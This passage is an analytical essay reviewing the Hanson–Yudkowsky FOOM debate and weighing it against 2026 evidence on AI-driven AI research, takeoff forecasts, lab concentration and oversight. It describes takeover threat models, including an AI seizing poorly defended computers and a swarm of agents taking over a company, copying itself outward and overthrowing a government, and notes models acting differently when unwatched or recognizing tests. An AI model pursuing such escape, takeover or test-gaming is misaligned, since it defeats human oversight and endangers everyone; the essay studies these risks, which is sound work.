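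Later writers also broadened the term "recursive self-improvement". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to cases where humans still do almost all the work. Yudkowsky had wanted to keep the term for an AI that rewrites its own mind, and the keyhole argument concerns that narrower case.

### Sudden jumps

*Hard Takeoff* (2 December) gives reasons to expect a sudden rise in ability even if self-improvement is slow at first. One is hardware overhang, in which far more computing power is available than existing AIs can use.

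Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if ten thousand times as much hardware makes it improve only ten times as fast, it needs five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on the larger machine, so it has a bigger effect and is more likely to lead to another. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it starts a chain reaction. He noted that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

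There could also be an overhang in speed. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once largely because each one is slow. If so, the first people to learn how to make a computer think well might find that it thinks much faster than they do.

This is a better argument for speed than the keyhole argument, because it doesn't depend on how returns behave over many rounds. But the hardware windfall would come only once, so although it could take an AI past its rivals in a day, the AI would then have to keep its lead by other means. Hanson's only response, in *Wrapping Up*, was that an AI would have less of a hardware advantage over brain emulations than over people.

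Yudkowsky expected insight to produce another jump. Evolution works by trial and error, making small changes to existing designs, but a scientist who understands a problem can skip most of that search. The "real FOOM" would come when the AI could do AI theory and write a better version of the textbook its makers had learned from. He thought this would happen around the time the AI could do most of what humans do.

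At the end of the post, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's summary, in which a primitive AI makes itself sophisticated, did not fully represent his views. It was "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one." An AI might also get most of the way with its programmers' help. The scenario is therefore more likely than Hanson's version of it, because it can happen in several ways. It is also somewhat easier to believe than the version in *Stuck In Throat*, since a stupid AI doesn't have to do all the early work on itself.

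### Why the gains would stay in one place

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December), Yudkowsky listed three paths he thought possible:

- Programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand how minds work, and explodes. He called this the major nightmare scenario.
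- Programmers push an AI smoothly up to the level of an average human, without its being able to improve itself. He thought this was unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.
- Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a Friendly AI that can prove its changes to itself are safe. The need for proof slows it down, and its better understanding speeds it up.

He also did not expect programmers to be able to push an AI past the level of a very smart human, to mildly superhuman, while it kept improving smoothly and still had no insight into its own workings. Nor did he expect a large population of specialized AIs to trade knowledge and skills and grow together along an exponential curve. He took this second scenario to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might have got it wrong.

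Yudkowsky had two objections to the population of specialists. The first was that human abilities depend on each other. A computer can beat people at chess in its own inhuman way, but he doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a human biologist without also giving it the ability to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that narrow to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

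The second was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build other thoughts on top of that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. This would be a problem even if both ran the same code, and a much worse one if different teams had designed them. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers could already get databases of chess games or other examples, but that nobody bought ready-made thoughts to plug into a new program, because it was easier to learn everything again from the data. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to sell, so an AI that made them would keep most of the benefit.

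Hanson replied on 6 December in *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that nearly every technology starts in a "dizzying variety" of forms, as with steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settles on a few. As people learn what works, they adopt common standards, and anyone who sticks with an odd design tends to lose out. AI researchers used incompatible designs, he said, because they cared more about writing papers than about building real systems, and companies would try much harder to make their products work together. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

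Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby wasn't an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson said babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and their parents direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, but thought an AI would need much less built in. Hanson thought it would have to inherit big chunks of what humans had already learned. By this point they agreed that both structure and content mattered, but disagreed about how much of each a new AI would need.

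Yudkowsky was describing AI as it was in 2008, while Hanson was predicting what it would become once it was profitable. Hanson's prediction had more historical support. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't account for the ways rivals can catch up without reading an AI's thoughts. They can hire its programmers, work out the methods those programmers used, or train a new system on similar data. Yudkowsky admitted that general insights would be easier to trade than particular thoughts. But he thought that any AIs able to understand and use each other's insights could already do AI theory, so the foom should have started by then.

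In his comment on *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky placed AI among the cliffs, which for him included more than a big jump in ability. Progress could also be naturally hard to share, or a participant might leave a sharing agreement and still take over, perhaps while watching what the others publish. *Hard Takeoff* argues for the big jump, and *Permitted Possibilities* argues that sharing would be difficult. Even if Hanson was right about standards, then, he still had to answer the argument for a big jump.

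Yudkowsky thought that people would be left behind in any case. Even if AIs learned to trade improvements, they could not install them in a human brain, so humans would be like a country that no one could invest in. He also thought that people could not count on having time to react. In a nuclear accident, he wrote, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second, and computers also run far faster than human thought.

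Hanson doubted that speed of thought would be enough. In a comment on Hanson's post *Whither Manufacturing?* (2 December), Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by mail and use them to build molecular machines. Hanson replied that this meant a "week-old box" would know enough to turn a few proteins into a manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

### Two years instead of a week

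In *What I Think, If Not Why* (11 December), Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He still thought a foom would probably be fast by human standards if it happened at all. But he added that his core argument did not require a foom to take only a week, and that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument."

Hanson had objected most strongly to hourly doubling, and Yudkowsky was now saying that his argument didn't need it. If a takeover took two years, even the sixty doublings Hanson thought it would require would come only once every 12 days, a rate within Hanson's own forecast for the next era of growth. But Hanson expected the whole world economy to grow that fast, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to do it alone.

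Hanson wrote that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of." Projects have kept secrets for that long, but this one would also have to hide whatever it did with its growing abilities, or ensure that nobody who noticed could stop it. Yudkowsky's argument depends more on secrecy the slower the takeoff is, and his three posts say little about how a project would maintain it.

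The list also confirms Hanson's account of Yudkowsky's views on design. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "mostly about architecture" and that architecture is mostly about deep insights, with Bayes nets as the typical example. He did not estimate how many more insights AI needed or how soon people would find them. When Hanson raised this on 7 December, Yudkowsky said that whether such insights exist and whether anyone will find them in reasonable time are separate questions. The questions are separate, but Hanson's doubt in *Stuck In Throat* was about the second, which Yudkowsky did not answer.

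### The three smaller doubts

Hanson had asked whether a single "smarts" parameter could describe what diverse AIs can do. The comparison with toasters and dishwashers comes closest to an answer. If most human abilities depend on the same underlying machinery, an AI that gets that machinery right should improve at nearly everything, and one number might roughly summarize its abilities. The argument is serious, but it applies best to AIs that think like people. It doesn't rule out an AI with a different design that is brilliant at some jobs and hopeless at others.

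Yudkowsky gave a more direct answer to Hanson's question about slowing an AI down near human level to examine its goals. Hanson raised the idea again in *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (5 December), suggesting that worried developers would isolate their creations, test their values and slow their growth. Yudkowsky replied that this would not work, because an AI would have to make a billion changes to itself in a row without altering its basic goals, and its makers would have to get every one of those goals right. Testing would not solve the problem, he said, because the AI would later face different conditions. It might behave well while it was weak and watched, but differently once it was powerful and unobserved.

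That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. But Hanson then asked why developers would learn *nothing* useful about what an AI would want later by watching it pass through near-human levels, and the book includes no reply. Six days later Yudkowsky wrote that testing is "not sufficient to guarantee" that an AI has the right values, but Hanson had not asked for a guarantee. Developers who caught even half of the badly designed AIs this way would be much better off than developers who caught none.

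Yudkowsky said least about Hanson's suggestion that fast brain emulations might track and manage a foom. He argued that emulated people would have trouble keeping up, because the human brain is "a huge mass of spaghetti code" that nobody designed for upgrades, and better-designed minds would not trust it with important work. That is a reason to think emulations would lose a competition with AIs. But they wouldn't have to be as clever as an AI to contain it if they could see what it was doing and stop it in time. Fast emulations might be able to do that, at least in the early stages, and Yudkowsky did not explain why it would not be enough.

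## What later evidence says about speed, concentration and architecture

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, their best example of a self-improving AI was Eurisko, from the 1980s. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and outside groups have started to measure how much difference this makes.

### How fast AI speeds up AI research

One of the steepest trends so far is in how well AI models choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and a fixed budget of computing time. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for every contestant. A model that matches a human expert's score with half the computing time counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared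 with every 14 months before that. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts.

Doubling every hour would be about 2,200 times as fast as doubling every three months. At the three-month rate, an AI's skill at choosing experiments improves by about 5% in a week, which is all the time that the position in *Stuck In Throat* allows for a foom. That rate is slower even than the doubling time of a week to a month that Hanson expected for the next economy, though the comparison is loose because economic output and skill at choosing experiments are very different. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same test by the models' final results instead of the computing time they saved, performance doubled every 14.6 months and did not speed up in December 2025.

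AI also does a growing share of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the result by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending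 on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

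Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, reasons backward from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. If only software efficiency improves faster, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, the speedup in software is only the square root of the speedup in labor, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra roughly guesses that they now work ten times as fast, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

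So the loop Yudkowsky described has begun, with people still leading most of the work. Hanson was also right that something would dampen it, since on Cotra's figures a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled progress. But the present pace does not show how fast the loop will run later. Yudkowsky expected a long slow stretch before the fast one, so a slow start fits both men's views. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year.

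It may not compound if people remain the bottleneck. Models are still worse than researchers at judging which ideas deserve work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best reported model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose new work, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

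The most useful evidence would be how much research speeds up as AI does more of it while computing power grows no faster than before. If progress goes from twice the old pace to four times and then eight, the returns are explosive, as in Yudkowsky's equations. If AI does nearly all the work and progress stays at two or three times the old pace, Hanson was right about the dampening.

### Forecasts in late 2026

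Forecasters now disagree about this too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20%. Both mean an explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert.

Erdil says they differ mainly in how strongly each believes in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AIs use them so much more efficiently that they keep producing better AIs, through many orders of magnitude of improvement, before the process stops. They might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

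In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeoff by one hand-coded AI below 1%. Erdil's 20% is for a less extreme explosion, which could take months, start with AIs that are already very capable and happen at several companies. Still, 20% is a strikingly high figure for the skeptic in the 2026 conversation to give any fast takeoff.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on its board, is more worried about the near future. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He puts the risk of AI takeover in the same period nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He grants, however, that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive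 self-improvement*).

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from Christiano in which AI takes over within perhaps 6 to 12 months, without needing a one-week foom. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. For this to work, the people in charge must fail to stop it for months, which could happen if they didn't notice or thought the losses from stopping would be too great. Christiano expects slowing down to be "very costly and painful".

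Hanson was right that a slower takeoff gives people more time to react, but they also have to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to lose control gradually, with no single moment when anyone has to decide. A gradual loss would be easier to survive than a sudden one if people watched for it, but it might not look like an emergency until late.

### Whether one project is pulling ahead

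The public evidence on concentration favors Hanson so far. More than one company is near the front of AI development, and Häggström sees signs that both OpenAI and Anthropic are close to recursive self-improvement. A commenter on the 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that any technology company with the right researchers could usually raise enough money to come close to matching the best models.

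But companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Mowshowitz's post on METR's report points out that the acceleration is hard to miss when Anthropic's internal models are included, but that without them one could still argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from a single jump. A company also decides how much computing power to give its own AIs, and may use far more than any customer can buy. One company could therefore be months ahead of another even if the two look equal from the outside.

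METR's data contain a possible sign that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. The speedup at Anthropic is about 1.9, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two less dramatic explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Leading projects also depend on outside resources to grow. Another commenter on the 2023 essay thought events had clearly favored Hanson on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Such a project needs investors, customers and chipmakers, any of which could withdraw. This dependence is close to what Hanson meant when he said that people overestimate self-sufficiency, and it makes these projects very different from the brain in a box that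 worried Yudkowsky. It would matter less in a software-only explosion, because a company could run it on chips it already had.

The evidence on leaks is harder to judge. Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close together, and Christiano thinks AI companies' security is weak enough for someone to steal their models or the methods for building them. But Christiano sees this as a danger, because a company that wanted to slow down would know that a thief might carry on. A theft by one government would also add only one powerful competitor, which is much less than the broad sharing through trade that Hanson had in mind.

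How much a lead matters depends on what AI can do in the physical world. Cotra (2026) says in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that a country could probably impose its will on everyone else if its six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons. She thinks this could happen if superhuman AI can invent new physical technology in weeks. On the slower view she describes, AI must first automate the physical industries that supply it, such as chipmaking, which would take years and have effects everyone could see.

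If the second-best project stays three months behind while doubling times get shorter, the gap in ability will grow. For Hanson's view to hold, the lag must shrink as research speeds up. Settling the question would require internal scores from several companies over a year or two, so nobody outside the companies can check this now.

### Simple designs trained on human knowledge

Large language models fit neither man's picture. Each is a large network with a fairly simple, repetitive design, called a transformer, and learns by predicting text drawn from much of what people have written. Nobody types in facts as Lenat did for Cyc, and the design did not come from the sort of mathematics that produced Bayes nets.

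The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions each man made between 2008 and 2013.

| Question | Who did better | The essay's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Language models need nothing from it |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky | AI was advancing, and emulation looked as distant as in 2008 |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | Hanson | Designs converged, and engineers reuse and combine trained networks |
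| Do one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson | Progress since 2012 depended on much larger training runs |
| Does the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Too unclear to call | Game-playing AIs and language models point different ways |

The essay gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky's worst miss was on computing power. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. One commenter on the essay wrote that the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020, while algorithms became 44 times as efficient. Other commenters thought computing power and algorithms had contributed about equally to progress in image recognition. METR is confident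 that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so the balance may be shifting toward Yudkowsky.

The row on human knowledge is the most important for Hanson's distinction between architecture and content. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a system with the right architecture could do without centuries of human skill. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If they are a better guide to future AI than Go programs are, Hanson seems right to have emphasized content but wrong to have been enthusiastic about entering it by hand.

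Yudkowsky has admitted that he misjudged deep learning, the method of training large networks with many layers. In 2021 he wrote that it had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson, but he did not think this helped Hanson's case. In another discussion, which the essay quotes, he said that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because simple systems like GPT-3 worked across many subjects and he believed Hanson had expected each subject to need its own training. The essay reports a search of the debate that found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalize this well. He had predicted that a human-level AI would be broad, which is a different claim. A commenter was harder on Hanson, arguing that his praise for Cyc implied that deep learning could not work at all.

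The scoring of shared knowledge also drew objections. Some commenters said that engineers mostly train each new language model from scratch, and that averaging two networks works only if they share their early training. Others pointed to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Hobbyists were already using GPT-4's answers to improve small models, even though they had no access to GPT-4's internals.

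Distillation is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim that it would be hard for AIs to trade what they learned. He was largely right that two networks store their concepts in incompatible ways. This incompatibility mattered less than he expected, because distillation lets a model learn from a rival model's answers without access to its internal representations.

But nobody can distill a model without access to its outputs, so a company can slow the spread of an ability by not releasing the AI that has it. A controlled test would give a follower with a different design only the leader's outputs, then measure how much of the leader's new ability it gained and how quickly. The result would show how much of its advantage a leader can keep once others can use its product. As for content, an AI that became as broadly capable as today's language models without learning from human text would be strong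 evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### Smarts, slowing down and emulations

Hanson's doubt about a single "smarts" parameter has held up fairly well. METR's main measure of progress at Anthropic is such a parameter. It combines many benchmarks into one index, which is useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments efficiently, while the best model that Baig and colleagues report did worse than people at judging research proposals. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the speedup extends to more complex work. A single number gives a rough idea of how good an AI is, but we could not use it to identify the week in which AI passed people. If these gaps close as models improve, the number will become more meaningful.

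Developers inspect their models' goals, as Hanson hoped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment and describes a review conducted before the company uses a new model internally. It has a section on harm from "known misalignment", so inspection does find something. It also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which is a version of Yudkowsky's objection that an AI may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

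Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July 2026, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as models improve.

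There is less evidence of the slowdown Hanson had in mind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Short leads make it less likely that one project will take over, but they also give every project a reason not to stop, because its competitors could soon overtake it.

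Developers also need to know when to slow down. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. If experts with access to internal data can't agree months later on whether a company crossed its own threshold, it will be hard to slow down at the right point. A developer could test Hanson's idea by holding a model near human level for some months, recording what staff believed about the model's goals, and checking those beliefs against how more capable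 successors behaved.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so emulations have not helped to manage AI, and Hanson's expectation that they would arrive first looks wrong. His underlying idea was that fast minds could watch a takeoff that is too quick for people. Anthropic now uses automated monitoring to check what its models do inside the company, so AIs do some of the watching that Hanson wanted emulated people to do. These monitors are fast enough, but they may share some hidden faults with the models they check, whereas an emulated person would start with human values.
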